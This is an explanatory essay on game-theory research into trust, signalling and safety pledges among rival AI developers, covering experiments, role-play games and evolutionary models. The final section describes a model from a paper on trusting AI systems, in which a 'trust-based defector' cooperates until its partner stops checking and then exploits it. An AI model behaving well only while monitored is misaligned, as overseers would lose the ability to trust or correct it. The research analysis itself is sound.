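### When a player sees the other's move with error

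Grim trigger is a poor strategy if players sometimes misread each other. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber had a computer reverse some of their subjects' choices, in most versions of the experiment with a probability of one in eight. Both players saw the altered moves, but not what the other had intended. At that rate, an error has a 23 per cent chance in each round of permanently ending cooperation between two grim-trigger players who both intend to cooperate.

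Subjects adapted by becoming more patient. Many waited for two or three apparent defections before retaliating, or returned to cooperation after a period of punishment. Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate that strategies broadly like these accounted for 47 per cent of play without errors and 74 per cent with them. Cooperation with errors was at least comparable to what Dal Bó and Fréchette would expect without them. FORRT, which records replications, lists one attempt to repeat the study, which succeeded.

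Allowing for honest mistakes requires more trust at the outset, unless there is some way to tell a mistake from a breach. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and δ at 0.75, a player who retaliates only after the second defection gets 2.25 against a partner who always defects, and the defector gets 11. Waiting for the second defection raises the trust threshold from 20 to 64 per cent. It also lets a rival defect once, apologise and cooperate from then on, earning 14 instead of the 12 from cooperating throughout.

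Experiments suggest that information about intentions helps. When Rand and Fudenberg let players see what their partners had intended as well as what happened, cooperation recovered to about the level of games without errors, and most players responded only to the intention. Similarly, if a developer shared a test result late, an explanation that a rival could check might help restore cooperation.

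Cooperation also depends on how accurate players' information about each other's moves is. Matsushima and Toyama (2011), whose experiment Dal Bó and Fréchette summarise, gave each player a private report of the partner's move. In the first round, 78 per cent of subjects cooperated when the reports were right 90 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent when they were right 60 per cent of the time. The lower figure is about what one would expect in a one-off game with those payoffs.

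Acemoglu and Wolitzky's theory implies that private misperceptions do more damage than shared ones, but the evidence is mixed. In an experiment with only 16 subjects, players cooperated in 68 per cent of their choices if they learned afterwards when the experimenters had tampered with their payoffs, and in 21 per cent if they did not. A larger experiment by Aoyagi and colleagues found a much smaller difference. When both players saw the same faulty reports, 73 per cent opened with cooperation, compared with 61 per cent when the reports were private and 65 per cent when there were no errors. Evans and Sesmero (2022), in *Noisy Payoffs in Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that players cooperated less when payoffs varied randomly, which may lead a player to the wrong conclusion about a partner.

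### Promises and threats in a game against an AI

If players can talk before they start, they can say how they will respond to each other. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) compares what people said with what they did. The 234 participants each played seven repeated games, most of them against GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, and knew when their partner was an AI. In each round, both players earned 30 points if they both cooperated and 17 if they both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 37 and the cooperator got nothing. With a 0.8 chance of another round, these payoffs put the trust threshold at about 27 per cent.

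Participants who could not chat with their partner, GPT-5.2, cooperated in 49 per cent of rounds. One conversation before the game raised this to 84 per cent, and a conversation before every round added less than one percentage point. GPT-5.2 cooperated at the start of about nine in ten games or more, with or without chat, so the conversation mainly changed what the participants did. The researchers classify 40 per cent of the participants without chat as defecting unconditionally, even though GPT-5.2 rarely defected first. These participants cooperated too little given how their partner behaved, and talking seems to have corrected most of this. The measured effect may be somewhat inaccurate, because the group without chat played at a different university from the groups that chatted.

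Participants almost always kept their promises to cooperate, but when a partner defected they carried out their threats to punish only about half the time. This affects how well repetition can protect a commitment, because the thresholds derived above assume that retaliation is certain. With the earlier payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and δ at 0.75, a defector gets 8 from a partner who retaliates and 20 from one who goes on cooperating. If the chance of retaliation is only 50 per cent, the defector expects 14, more than the 12 it would get by cooperating, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma again. In this example, the chance of retaliation has to be at least two thirds for cooperating to pay as well as defecting. A developer's threat to stop sharing if its rival does may therefore fail to deter a rival that expects it to relent.

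People also played differently against the AI than against another person. When they could chat before every round, the most common strategy against a person was *tit for tat*, which starts with cooperation and then copies the other player's last move. It had an estimated share of 40 per cent. The researchers found no tit for tat against GPT-5.2, where the most common strategy was unconditional cooperation. But defection was rare in those games, so many of these participants may have had none to punish.

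### How a costly first step changes beliefs

An untrustworthy rival can easily say the same things as a trustworthy one. A *costly signal* is a step that a trustworthy party is more willing to take than an untrustworthy one, so taking it is evidence of the party's intentions. For example, a developer might send a rival the full results of an embarrassing safety test without waiting for anything in return.

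Suppose a developer's trust in its rival starts at 0.3. A trustworthy rival would take such a step with probability 0.9 and an untrustworthy one with probability 0.2. Out of 100 such rivals, 30 are trustworthy and 27 of those take the step, as do 14 of the 70 untrustworthy ones. The probability that a rival that has taken the step is trustworthy is therefore 27/41, or 66 per cent. That is just under the two-thirds threshold of the one-off test-sharing game, so the developer should still hold back its own results.

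A second step, with the same probabilities, raises trust past the threshold. About 24.3 of the 27 trustworthy rivals take it, but only 2.8 of the 14 untrustworthy ones, so trust is now 24.3 / 27.1, or 90 per cent. Trust rises this much only if the second step is independent evidence. If the 14 took the first step as part of a plan to look reliable, they will all take the second one too, and trust falls slightly, to 24.3 / 38.3, or 63 per cent.

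If the rival doesn't take the first step, the developer's trust in it drops from 30 to about 5 per cent, since only 3 of the 59 rivals that hold back are trustworthy. A company that meant well but waited for its lawyers would therefore look much the same as one that never intended to cooperate.

### When an untrustworthy rival would imitate the step

These probabilities depend on how much each kind of rival stands to lose by taking the step. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, shows that trustworthy players can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks to achieve mutual cooperation. Kydd was writing about states. His model has two rounds, and the first can be smaller or larger than the second. A trustworthy player has the payoffs of an assurance game, and an untrustworthy player has those of a prisoner's dilemma. Neither player knows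 which kind the other is.

In *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (2020), Yoder and Haynes turned the model into an experiment with real money. In the second round, a trustworthy player got $1 from mutual cooperation and $0.67 from exploiting a cooperator, while an untrustworthy player got $0.67 from mutual cooperation and $1 from exploiting a cooperator. Both types got $0.33 from mutual defection and nothing from cooperating when the other player defected. The first-round payoffs were these amounts multiplied by a factor between 0.2 and 2.

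When trust is 0.3, an untrustworthy player can imitate a trustworthy one by cooperating in the first round. This always earns it 33 cents less than defecting, times the size of that round. But it may deceive a trustworthy partner, whom the player can then exploit in the second round for $1 instead of $0.33. The chance that the partner is trustworthy is 0.3, so the expected gain is 0.3 × 67 cents, or 20 cents, times the size of the second round. Imitation therefore earns more than defecting immediately if the first round is less than 0.6 times the size of the second.

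A trustworthy player has the same 20 cents to gain from being believed, but cooperating costs it less. Suppose the two rounds are the same size. Cooperating in the first round then earns it 33 cents more than defecting if its partner is also trustworthy, and 33 cents less if not. With a 30% chance that the partner is trustworthy, it loses 0.7 × 33 − 0.3 × 33, or about 13 cents, on average. This loss grows in proportion to the size of the first round, so the player will cooperate as long as the first round is no more than 1.5 times as large as the second. When the first round is between 0.6 and 1.5 times as large as the second, only trustworthy players cooperate in it.

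The range moves and shrinks as trust falls. At a trust of 0.1, the first round has to be between 0.2 and 0.25 times the size of the second. The range never disappears, so Kydd could claim that trustworthy players can reassure each other however little trust they start with. But choosing a step within such a narrow range requires knowing the other side's payoffs fairly well, and companies keep theirs private. A developer that starts with very little trust could easily choose a step so small that an untrustworthy developer would take it too, or one too large to risk.

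During the Cold War, the psychologist Charles Osgood worked out a practical version of this approach in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). One side would announce a small concession and carry it out on schedule, without first negotiating anything in return. It would invite the other side to respond in kind, choose concessions that the other could verify, and keep enough strength to defend itself. If the other side reciprocated, larger concessions would follow. Osgood called the method graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, or GRIT.

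Kydd's model gives a reason to make the steps larger over time. The more a developer is trusted, the more it could gain by betraying that trust, so faking a small gesture becomes more worthwhile. In the experiment, the smallest informative step is 0.6 times the size of the later dealings at a trust of 0.3, and as large as those dealings at 0.5. Osgood's advice to give up nothing vital protects the side that goes first, but it also tends to make the concession easy to fake.

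Reassurance may not always require a sacrifice. In *Costly Concealment*, Yoder and Spaniel (2022) model states that reassure each other simply by keeping up a cooperative public narrative. Earlier scholars had dismissed such narratives as cheap talk because they assumed a hostile state could keep one up without sacrificing anything.

### An experiment that set the starting level of trust

Yoder and Haynes could test Kydd's claim directly because they controlled how much trust players started with. They recruited 321 people, nearly all undergraduates at Purdue University, and told each pair that each player had a one-third, one-half or two-thirds chance of being trustworthy. Between the first and second rounds, players guessed whether their partner was trustworthy and said how confident they were.

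The mechanism worked in the direction Kydd predicted. Trustworthy players made up less than 60 per cent of those who cooperated in the smallest first rounds, but nearly 85 per cent in the largest. Players' trust also rose more when their partner cooperated in a larger first round. Pairs of trustworthy players were most likely to end up cooperating when the first round was medium-sized.

Trustworthy players cooperated less often than the theory predicts. In 14 of the 18 combinations of trust and size, two trustworthy players should always have cooperated in the second round. They did so just over 40 per cent of the time at the most favourable size, with all levels of trust pooled. When trust started at two thirds, the highest rate was 54 per cent. When it started at one third, 60 to 80 per cent of these pairs ended in conflict at middling sizes, including two sizes at which the theory predicts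 no conflict.

This is the best support so far for the claim that cooperation falls short of what rational models predict when trust is low. But the shortfall was large even when two players in three were trustworthy, and lower trust made it larger. The prediction of 100 per cent also assumes that trustworthy players expect each other to cooperate. Once some of them hold back, caution becomes more reasonable for the rest.

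Yoder and Haynes therefore also worked out when cooperating earned more, given how people in the experiment actually behaved. When cooperation was the better choice, trustworthy players still defected in the first round 43 per cent of the time. The clearest example comes from the condition with the highest starting trust, where trust was two thirds and the first round was 0.6 times the size of the second. Cooperating in the first round there earned an average of $0.91 over the whole game, compared with $0.65 for defecting.

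It is less clear whether these players also acted against their own beliefs. Those who had defected were more pessimistic at the start, or at least slower to change their minds. After seeing a partner cooperate, they raised their trust by 19 percentage points, while those who had cooperated raised theirs by 25. The defectors also guessed their partner's type correctly only 65 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for the cooperators. Much of the missing cooperation may therefore have come from players acting sensibly on mistaken beliefs. Yoder and Haynes allow that dislike of risk may also have contributed.

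Practice helped in the repeated games but not here, although each session had between 24 and 43 pairings. The stakes and the starting trust changed from one pairing to the next, which may have made the right lesson harder to learn.

Real adversaries may be harder to reassure than students with randomly assigned types. *Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2020) reports two survey experiments with the American public about the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Costly signals were most likely to change the beliefs of people who needed reassurance least, which pushed opinions further apart. A safety concession could likewise divide opinion inside a rival company, reassuring staff who already favoured cooperation but not the sceptics.

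### A race that seems about to end

Repetition helps only if there are future rounds in which to repay cooperation or punish cheating. If both players know which round is the last, neither has anything to lose by defecting in it, so both will. Cooperation in the round before then won't be rewarded, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

People follow this logic only partly. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó compared prisoner's dilemmas that had a random ending with ones that had a fixed number of rounds. Subjects cooperated significantly more in the games with a random ending, even when both kinds had the same expected length. A later analysis of games with a known ending found that cooperation always dropped close to zero in the last round.

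A race for advanced AI has no announced final round, but a developer may come to believe that whoever builds a sufficiently capable system first will no longer need its rivals' goodwill, and that this could happen soon. Such a belief lowers δ. In the game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a fall in the chance of another round from 0.75 to 0.55 raises the trust threshold from 20 to 69 per cent. Below 0.5, no amount of trust is enough. Even a developer that does not hold this belief has reason to expect its rival to defect if it thinks the rival holds it.

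The first step also fails as a signal when the final prize is too large relative to it. With trust at 0.3 and the payoffs of the reassurance experiment, a first step as large as the later dealings separates trustworthy rivals from untrustworthy ones. If the later stakes double, the same step is only half their size, below the minimum ratio of 0.6, and an untrustworthy rival would gain by imitating it.

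Time is also short, and after each trust-building step the other side needs some of it to check what happened and respond. In the belief-updating example, if two developers have time for only one step each, trust rises from 30 to 66 per cent, and both still do better by withholding their results.

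## An experiment framed as an AI race

In the repeated games described so far, players earn points each round, and neither loses anything just because the other is ahead. In a race, a small lead at the end can be worth more than everything earned before it. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied how people choose between speed and safety when there is a prize for finishing first.

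### The rules

Participants recruited through Prolific, an online platform for paid research volunteers, played in anonymous pairs. Each player represented a company competing with another for "technological supremacy". The instructions described a technological race and did not mention AI.

In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned more at once. The table shows what a player received each round, in units worth two pence:

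| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player chooses Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds. Each round from the fifth onward had a 20 per cent chance of being the last, which gives an average of nine rounds. The player with more steps at the end won 100 units, or £2, and tied players got 50 each. After every round, players saw each other's choice, earnings, risk and progress, but they could not send messages.

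Choosing Unsafe carried the risk of a setback, which wiped out everything the player had earned in the race. Only a player who won or tied could suffer one. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a cap of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the version of the experiment. Under the 60 per cent cap, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in two rounds out of five faced a 24 per cent chance of losing everything.

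### One race, worked through

Under the 60 per cent cap, if both players choose Safe throughout a race that ends after five rounds, they tie at five steps. Each gets 5 units from the rounds and 50 from the prize.

If one player chooses Unsafe in the first round and Safe from then on, it finishes with 5.5 steps to the rival's 5 and takes the whole prize. It earns 2.4 + 4 + 100, or 106.4, with a 12 per cent chance of losing it all, so its expected earnings are 93.6. The rival earns 4.6.

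The rival can prevent this by answering with one Unsafe choice in the second round. The players then tie at 5.5 steps, and each expects 49.3 units. That is far better for the rival than 4.6, but both would have done better if neither had chosen Unsafe.

The next table gives a player's expected earnings from a five-round race under each cap:

| Player's choices | Rival's choices | 10% cap | 60% cap | 90% cap |
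|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe throughout | Safe throughout | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| Unsafe once, then Safe | Safe throughout | 104.3 | 93.6 | 87.2 |
| Unsafe throughout | Safe throughout | 100.8 | 44.8 | 11.2 |
| Unsafe throughout | Unsafe throughout | 54 | 24 | 6 |
| Safe throughout | Unsafe throughout | 3 | 3 | 3 |

If players had to choose once between always Safe and always Unsafe, the type of game would depend on the cap. In a race of average length, two players who always choose Safe expect 59 units each. Two who always choose Unsafe expect 61.2 each under the 10 per cent cap, so mutual safety has no advantage. Under the 60 per cent cap, two who always choose Unsafe expect only 27.2 each, and the choice becomes an assurance game with a trust threshold of about 68 per cent. Under the 90 per cent cap, the threshold is about 3 per cent.

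However, players could change their choice every round. The second row of the table shows that a single Unsafe choice beats a rival who always chooses Safe, and earns a large payoff under every cap. Rivals therefore have an incentive to exploit a player who is known to always choose Safe, even when the risks are high.

### More risk did not make players safer

Fernández Domingos and Han publicly registered two main predictions before collecting data, and the results supported neither. They had expected people to choose Unsafe less often under the 90 per cent cap than under the 60 per cent cap, and a person's general attitude to risk to predict how often that person chose Unsafe.

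| Cap on the risk of a setback | Participants | Share of Unsafe choices from round 2 on |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% |

To measure attitudes to risk, the researchers had participants pick one of six gambles before the race, ranging from a certain 28 units to an even chance of 2 or 70. Those who picked riskier gambles were no more likely to choose Unsafe. If anything, the estimates suggest they were slightly less likely to.

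Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10 per cent version after noticing that many people opened with Unsafe and then responded to their opponent, which their first model had not predicted. A revised model implied that a lower cap would make a clearer difference, and participants did choose Unsafe more often under the 10 per cent cap. (One caption in the paper reverses this difference.) But the difference only just passes the usual test of statistical significance, and the researchers ran the three versions at different times with different mixes of people. South Africans made up 69 per cent of participants in the 10 per cent version and 23 per cent in the 60 per cent version. None of the differences between the caps is statistically significant once the analysis adjusts for nationality, other personal characteristics and earlier events in each race.

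### How players responded to their rivals

The data did not support Fernández Domingos and Han's predictions, so they looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people. They chose the questions for this exploratory analysis after seeing some of the data, so the answers need confirmation in a new experiment.

The clearest pattern is that players were more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had just done so. For players who had just chosen Safe and whose position in the race was average, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe (the exponential of the estimated coefficient, 0.607). If such a player would otherwise be equally likely to choose either, the probability of choosing Unsafe rises from 50 to about 65 per cent.

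The size of this effect depends on the statistical method. In the pre-registered analysis, which allows for some pairs being more prone to Unsafe choices than others, the odds increase by a factor of about 1.3, an estimate that narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading either figure as the causal effect of one move, because every choice depends on the whole history of the race.

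The effect of a player's position was more complicated than the paper's title suggests, because it depended on what the players had just chosen. When both had chosen Safe, each step of lead reduced the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, so a player who was behind was more likely to take risks. This result is fragile because it is significant only when the analysis also accounts for the player's first choice in the race. When a player had just chosen Unsafe, each step of lead instead raised the estimated odds of choosing it again by about a fifth. Falling behind may make a player who has been choosing Safe more likely to take risks, but the data do not support this as a general rule.

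People who opened with Unsafe were also somewhat more likely to choose it later. In the fullest analysis, their odds of doing so were about 1.2 times as high, again just short of statistical significance. The opening move may reflect a lasting inclination, or it may influence how both players act afterward.

### Starting Unsafe and then copying

Fernández Domingos and Han built a model with four strategies to find out which ones this kind of race rewards. Two are unconditional, always playing Safe or always playing Unsafe. The other two copy the opponent's last move from the second round on and differ only in their first move. A "safe starter" opens with Safe, which makes it a version of tit for tat, and an "unsafe starter" opens with Unsafe.

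The unsafe starter does well against a player who always chooses Safe, because it takes a half-step lead and then stops taking risks. When two unsafe starters meet, each copies the other's opening move and both stay Unsafe to the end, although either would switch to Safe if the other did so first. Under the 60 per cent cap, each earns an expected 27.2 units in an average race, less than half of the 59 they could have had.

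When an unsafe starter meets a safe starter, each copies the other's previous move, so both alternate between Safe and Unsafe. In a five-round race, the unsafe starter chooses Unsafe three times and the safe starter twice, so the unsafe starter wins by half a step. It can expect 69.4 units under the 60 per cent cap, more than the 55 from mutual safety, but only 49.9 under the 90 per cent cap. The threat of being copied therefore discourages a first Unsafe move only when the risk is high enough.

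This explains the equilibria that Fernández Domingos and Han find. Under the 10 and 60 per cent caps, the only stable outcomes consist of players who always choose Unsafe or start with Unsafe, and these players end up choosing it in every round. Under the 90 per cent cap, the only stable strategy is the safe starter. Always choosing Safe is not stable under any of the three caps.

The safe starter succeeds under the 90 per cent cap partly because the rules, oddly, allow only winners to suffer a setback. Against a player who always chooses Unsafe, it stays half a step behind, faces no risk and collects 16.6 units on average. If it also chose Unsafe from the start, the two would tie and its expected payoff would be 6.8 units. Coming second would not protect a developer from an AI accident that harmed everyone.

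Fernández Domingos and Han then simulated a population of players who sometimes copy the strategy of someone who earns more. If players respond strongly to differences in earnings, the model predicts almost no Unsafe choices under the 90 per cent cap, whereas real participants made them more than half the time. To match the data, the researchers had to make players respond very weakly to those differences. At the best-fitting setting, a player who compares earnings with someone making 50 units more, half the value of the prize, copies that person's strategy only 62 per cent of the time. The model reproduces the general pattern across the three caps, but mainly because it includes a lot of randomness in whether players copy each other.

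### Too little safety, by which standard?

The equilibria give one way to judge whether participants cooperated less than a rational model predicts. Under the 10 and 60 per cent caps, the model predicts Unsafe in every round, but participants were safer than that, choosing Safe 36 and 44 per cent of the time respectively. Under the 90 per cent cap, it predicts Safe in every round, but participants were much less safe, choosing Unsafe 56 per cent of the time.

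Individual players may have chosen well despite that shortfall. In a nine-round race under the 90 per cent cap, a player might face an opponent who chooses Unsafe five times, which is close to the actual average. If the player always chooses Safe, they lose the race and get 7 units. If they choose Unsafe in the same five rounds as the opponent, they tie and expect 32, and if they add a sixth Unsafe choice, they win and expect about 46. Taking risks is therefore the better reply to an opponent who takes this many, even though both players could have had 59 by staying safe.

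Fernández Domingos and Han did not measure trust, so it is impossible to tell whether players acted on their own beliefs. An open question in the closing questionnaire asked whether players had expected their competitor to choose Safe or Unsafe more often, but the paper gives no figures for the answers. A player who opened with Unsafe may have feared that the competitor would do the same, or hoped to exploit a competitor who chose Safe.

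Players also could not communicate, so the experiment does not show whether promising to stay safe, explaining an Unsafe move or proposing a return to safety would have helped. Conversation raised cooperation considerably in several of the experiments already described, and a single message might help two players who both started unsafe and became stuck in mutual risk-taking.

The risk of a setback also fell only on the player who had taken it. With AI, people worry mainly about harm to others, including rivals and the public. A shared risk would give each player a reason to want the other to be safe, but a careful player could then suffer from a careless rival's accident. The rules even favoured gambling by a player who was behind, since Unsafe choices carried a penalty only if they brought at least a tie.

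Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how much of the Unsafe behaviour came from competition and how much from the higher pay for each Unsafe round. Testing that would require a version with no rival, or one with no prize for finishing first.

### Acting out the race

Unlike the experiment, *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing game about the development of advanced AI, lets players negotiate, make agreements, act in secret and break their word. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019) describes a version in which the players represent the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies, Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn, they bargain and then commit to public and private actions. They divide a limited supply of AI talent among research projects, and dice determine whether the research succeeds. A facilitator decides how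 other actions turn out and tells the players how the world has changed.

*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. It reports that a race generally develops between the technology firms, and that players running those firms stress safety to governments but often neglect it internally. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* quotes this finding. International agreements also came up repeatedly, as did doubts about whether they would hold.

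One online game shows how an agreement could fail. The teams had agreed to stop most research on AI capabilities and concentrate on safety, although companies outside the four teams carried on. When China's team came close to winning through its strength in cyber operations, the American team agreed to ignore Alphabet's research on cyber weapons. Alphabet also began work on artificial general intelligence, reasoning that if somebody was going to build it, a company that had done a lot of safety research should be first. China's team responded with a military attack. One of the American players was later unnerved by how easily they had given up cooperation for a slim chance of winning.

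Students in the promise experiments mostly kept their word, but their partners could see whether they had. In the game, companies reassured a government that could not easily see how they divided their researchers' time, which may explain the difference.

These games provide much weaker evidence of cause and effect than a controlled experiment. Fernández Domingos and Han gave every pair the same payoffs and recorded each choice, so anyone can count how often one Unsafe move followed another. In *Intelligence Rising*, payoffs depend partly on the facilitator's view of the world. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a game in Paris in which the American team blocked chip exports to China, and the facilitator announced that this had raised the odds of an invasion of Taiwan. Another facilitator might have judged the odds differently and sent the game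 in another direction.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues based their conclusions on structured questioning of the three senior facilitators rather than a count of players' decisions, so words such as "generally" and "often" are not based on measured percentages. The game is mainly a teaching tool and starts from conditions resembling a race, so players' racing is not evidence that companies would race under other conditions.

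Some evidence supports role play as a forecasting method. Avin and colleagues cite research on conflicts in which groups acting out the parties predicted their actual decisions much better than people who only tried to imagine being them. That advantage presumably depends on players knowing something about the people they portray. Avin and colleagues observed that many players had some idea of what an American president cares about, but not of what the head of a technology company or an AI laboratory cares about. When such players neglect safety in private, they may be acting on their existing suspicions about AI companies.

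## Models of pledges: penalties, reputation and the exploitation of trust

Participants in the race experiment could not make promises, and players of *Intelligence Rising* made promises that nobody could enforce. Formal models can include a penalty for breaking a pledge, or a reputation that a broken pledge damages, and show the effect of each.

Most of these models use evolutionary game theory, which does not assume that players work out their best reply. As in the simulated population of the race experiment, typically 100 players, each with a fixed strategy, meet in pairs, compare earnings and sometimes copy one another. The probability of copying is 1 / (1 + e^(−β × difference)), where the difference is how much more the other player earns and β is how strongly players respond to it. With β at 0.1, a player copies someone who earns the same half the time, and someone who earns 10 more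 73 per cent of the time. Occasionally a player picks a strategy at random, so a strategy that has died out can return. The result is the share of time each strategy prevails in the long run. These models show which behaviour spreads when players imitate success, but they are a rough guide to a handful of companies that also plan ahead and study each other.

### A race in which developers may pledge

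*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) applies this method to a race between two developers. A safe developer moves one step per round, while an unsafe one saves money by skipping precautions and moves faster, at s steps per round. The first to finish wins a large prize. As in the race experiment, developers that tie share the prize, and an unsafe winner may lose everything to a disaster.

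In the main example, s is 1.5 and a safe race takes about 100 rounds. The prize is worth 100 units per round of a safe race, or 150 per round of an unsafe one, which is over sooner. Leaving out the small sums that developers earn and spend along the way, a developer can expect these payoffs per round:

| Risk of disaster | Both safe | Unsafe against safe | Both unsafe | Safe against unsafe | Type of game |
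|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 120 | 60 | 0 | Both prefer mutual risk-taking |
| 50% | 50 | 75 | 37.5 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 70% | 50 | 45 | 22.5 | 0 | Assurance game, trust threshold 82% |
| 90% | 50 | 15 | 7.5 | 0 | Assurance game, trust threshold 18% |

Two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones if the risk of disaster is above 1 − 1/s, which is one third here. But safe development spreads on its own only if the risk is above 1 − 1/(3s), or about 78 per cent, where the trust threshold falls below one half. Between these limits, unsafe development spreads even though both developers would be better off if both were safe. This is a prisoner's dilemma up to a risk of two thirds, and above that an assurance game that requires a lot of trust.

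Han and colleagues then let any developer offer to pledge safe development. The pledge takes effect only if the rival makes it too. A developer that declines faces no penalty, whatever it does. The model has five strategies:

| Strategy | Offers to pledge? | If both pledge | If there is no agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | No | – | Safe |
| Open risk-taker | No | – | Unsafe |
| Cheat | Yes | Unsafe | Unsafe |
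| Pledger | Yes | Safe, never punishes | Unsafe |
| Punishing pledger | Yes | Safe, punishes a cheat | Unsafe |

Pledgers develop safely only when their rival agrees to do the same, which protects them from open risk-takers. At a 50 per cent risk of disaster, a pledger and an open risk-taker both develop unsafely and earn 37.5 each, while two pledgers earn 50 each. Apart from any cost of making the pledge, a developer therefore loses nothing by offering one to a rival that may decline.

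The danger comes from cheats, which earn 75 against a pledger that does not punish them. A penalty in this model is a loss of speed. In the two cases that Han and colleagues examine most closely, punishment slows a cheat by 1 step per round, from 1.5 to 0.5. It also slows the punisher, by 0.3 steps in one case and 1 in the other. A punisher that loses 0.3 continues at 0.7 and still beats the cheat, but one that loses 1 stops completely and the cheat wins.

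When punishment harms the violator a lot and the punisher little, the model gives the best outcome for the developers at nearly every level of risk. Developers who openly take risks prevail when the risk is low, those who pledge safety and punish violators prevail in the lower part of the dilemma range, and those who are always safe prevail above that. When punishment harms the punisher as much as the violator, some violators survive, though pledges still reduce unsafe development. Han and colleagues suggest that damaging a violator's public reputation might be an effective penalty.

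An institution can impose the penalty instead, without any loss to the developer that kept its word. The results are similar if the cheat loses 1 step per round. They are weaker in the dilemma range if it loses only half a step, because it then still moves at 1 step per round, as fast as an honest developer. The model leaves out the institution's enforcement costs.

Han and colleagues prefer pledges to blanket penalties for unsafe development because regulators may not know how risky a new technology is. If the risk is low, blanket penalties prevent worthwhile risk-taking, whereas developers can decline to pledge. But this argument counts only the developers' payoffs, and a disaster in the model harms only the developer that caused it. If a disaster also harmed the public, two developers could both profit from declining a pledge that everyone else needed them to make.

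The model also assumes that cheating is always detected. *Both eyes open* (2023) extends an earlier version of the race with regulators that catch unsafe firms only some of the time, depending on the regulator's quality. Using the payoffs above, suppose a cheat wins if it escapes detection and gets nothing if it is caught. At a 50 per cent risk of disaster, a firm gains by cheating on a pledger unless the chance of detection is above one third. At a 35 per cent risk, the threshold is almost one half.

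### Reputation when nobody can impose a penalty

In *Words are not Wind*, Krellner and Han (2025) ask whether promises can work in a prisoner's dilemma without enforcement. Their answer depends on a *joint commitment*, a promise that counts only if both sides make it, like marriage vows. If two players had a joint commitment, everyone in the population judges them after their encounter. Those who kept it gain a good reputation, and those who broke it gain a bad one. Players who made no agreement can defect without blame.

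The most successful strategy is to make agreements only with players in good standing, keep them, and defect otherwise. It does well if the benefit of a partner's cooperation exceeds the cost of cooperating plus the cost of making the agreement. In one example, the benefit is 5.5 and each cost is 1, so two players who keep an agreement earn 3.5 each. A faker, who makes agreements in order to break them, earns 4.5 and leaves its victim with a loss of 2. But if observers misread one action in 100, only about one player in 100 will trust the faker after it breaks an agreement. Its average earnings from players who use the successful strategy fall to about 0.04 per meeting, while those players earn about 3.4 from each other.

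When the condition on costs and benefits holds, players cooperate more than 70 per cent of the time in almost all of the standard simulations. Cooperation declines somewhat when the benefit is very large compared with the cost of an agreement. Players who make agreements with anyone then become more common, and fakers exploit them.

Krellner and Han defend the rule of ignoring one-sided promises by arguing that, if observers judged a player who committed alone, its partner could escape judgement by never committing, and the player would have no reason to commit either. The rule also solves a problem in older models of reputation, where a player who refuses to cooperate with someone it distrusts may look bad to observers who trust that person. Under the rule, the player can avoid blame by declining the agreement.

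All players in the model begin by trusting each other. In a supplement, Krellner and Han consider what would happen if all players began with distrust instead. Nobody would make an agreement, so nobody could earn a good reputation, and the distrust would never end. They call the consequences "catastrophic" for players who cooperate only under an agreement. They add that the distrust lasts only if every player is selective. A player who makes agreements with anyone gives the others a chance to prove themselves, although it also exposes itself to fakers.

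Krellner and Han expect, based on reasoning rather than new simulations, that even a little initial trust, such as random opinions, would lead to the same long-run cooperation as full trust. Low trust and no trust therefore have very different consequences in this model. But recovering from low trust takes a great many encounters, and the leading developers may not have time for that. The model also assumes that everyone sees each encounter and knows for certain whether there was an agreement. A vague promise to take safety seriously would give observers much less to judge.

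### Behaving well until the checks lapse

A developer that has worked well with a rival for a year may stop examining everything the rival sends. In the model of trust in *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines* (Han, Perret and Powers, 2020), a player who has come to trust a partner checks it less often. The paper is mainly about people who use AI systems, but the model applies to any repeated prisoner's dilemma in which checking takes effort or resources.

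In the main example, mutual cooperation earns each player 1 per round and mutual defection earns 0. A player who defects on a cooperator gets 2, and the cooperator loses 1. Checking what the partner did reduces a player's payoff by 0.25. A "trusting cooperator" begins with tit for tat and checks every round. Once its partner has cooperated three more times than it has defected, the trusting cooperator checks with a probability of 25 per cent each round and otherwise cooperates without checking. If it catches a defection, it returns to tit for tat permanently.

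A "trust-based defector" exploits this by cooperating for the first three rounds and defecting from then on. The next table uses the model's formulas to show what the defector earns over 50 rounds, compared with what each of two trusting cooperators would earn:

| Chance of a check per round, once trusted | Expected rounds of exploitation | Defector's total | Total for each of two trusting cooperators |
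|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4 | 10.3 | 46.3 |
| 4% | 21.3 | 44.9 | 48.8 |
| 0% | 47 | 96.3 | 49.3 |

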